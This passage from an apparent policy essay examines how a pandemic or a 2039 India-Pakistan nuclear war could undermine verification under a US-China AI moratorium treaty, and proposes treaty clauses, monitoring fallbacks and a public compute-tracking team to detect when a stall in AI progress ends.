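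A natural outbreak need not damage trust much. But if American officials suspected a Chinese laboratory of causing the outbreak, or Chinese officials suspected an American one, each government would lose sight of the other's data centres when it most wanted to monitor them. Quarantines, charter flights and extra staff would also make monitoring more expensive, and in Gan's example, doubling the cost is enough to end cooperation.

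In a pandemic, many people would ask why governments were forbidding an AI that might find a cure. A larger general-purpose model would probably come too late for the first wave, since developers would have to train and test it. Drug companies developed covid vaccines quickly without one. It would be better to start with existing models and narrow ones that approved laboratories are allowed to train in an emergency. If vaccines kept failing against the virus for several years, the case for reviewing the moratorium would be much stronger.

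### A regional nuclear war in the twelfth year

Now suppose India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war in 2039 with 100 small weapons, the smallest war in Xia's famine study.

American and Chinese inspectors could still visit each other's data centres, but they would have to leave India. The draft counts every broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Thousands of chips in a burnt and radioactive city would therefore stay on the register, and nobody could be sure that soldiers or looters had not taken some. The draft also lets owners move chips in an emergency and report it afterwards. This is sensible when a city is under threat, but it also gives cheats a good excuse for moving chips without notice.

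The main chip factories in East Asia would survive, but fear of famine could lead governments to ban food exports and take over ships. Countries that import most of their food, such as South Korea, might struggle to keep industry running normally.

A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would probably damage trust between China and the United States more than a pandemic would. China supplies most of Pakistan's imported weapons, and the United States has grown closer to India, so each might suspect the other of helping its partner with military AI. Chinese and American generals would want better systems in case the war spread, but it would be a terrible time to build them because nuclear forces would already be on high alert. A new model would also do little to increase the food supply by the next harvest, and existing models could already help governments plan shipments and choose hardier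 crops.

### What governments could agree in advance

The simplest step is to mention pandemics and wars in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the parties did not foresee the change. Naming these catastrophes would weaken a country's argument that they were unforeseen.

An AI treaty could also delay withdrawals. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a country involved in an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. No nuclear-armed country has accepted that rule, so an AI treaty might need a milder one, such as a ban on leaving during the first year of a catastrophe. A desperate government could ignore the rule, but it would have to break the treaty openly instead of leaving legally.

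Monitoring needs a fallback that does not depend on travel. The United States and China could station inspectors near each other's largest data centres with several months of supplies, and install cameras and power meters that have backup electricity. Operators could slow the connections between chips that nobody can inspect rather than switch the chips off, so that hospitals could keep using existing models. Satellite pictures could support a provisional write-off of chips lost in a war zone until inspectors can visit.

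Decisions also need a fallback for when American and Chinese representatives cannot meet. The existing limits should continue, and an emergency tightening should stay in force until the representatives can vote on it. Normal inspections should restart on a date set when they are suspended, unless both governments agree to postpone them, so that a short interruption does not turn into one lasting years, as happened under New START.

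### When a stall ends

Nobody decides when a stall in AI progress ends, so setting conditions for ending one is no use. Whoever finds the idea that restarts progress may work for a company or army with strong reasons to keep it secret, so the useful preparation is to watch for signs that progress has resumed.

A small public team could use the best published methods to train a model to the same standard every year, and record how much compute it took. A sharp fall in compute would be an early warning. The team could also track unusually large orders for chips and electricity, and watch for leading researchers who stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that other countries were probably working on a bomb.

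Many of the team's alarms would be false. Suppose a plateau has a 5 percent chance of ending in any year, and the team would notice 80 percent of real endings but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of other years. Then only about 30 percent of its alarms would be real. The first response should therefore be modest, such as repeating the result and asking large developers to report their training runs. If other laboratories confirm the result, governments could reopen talks on a moratorium. The work would be safer in a national measurement institute than in a campaign group that depends on donors.

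The end of a chip shortage is easier to foresee, because advanced factories take years to build. Recovery from a collapse of civilisation would be slower still, but there might be nobody who remembered what to watch for. Anyone storing seeds and medical books for survivors could add a plain account of why people had feared superintelligence and what they had learned about making it safe.
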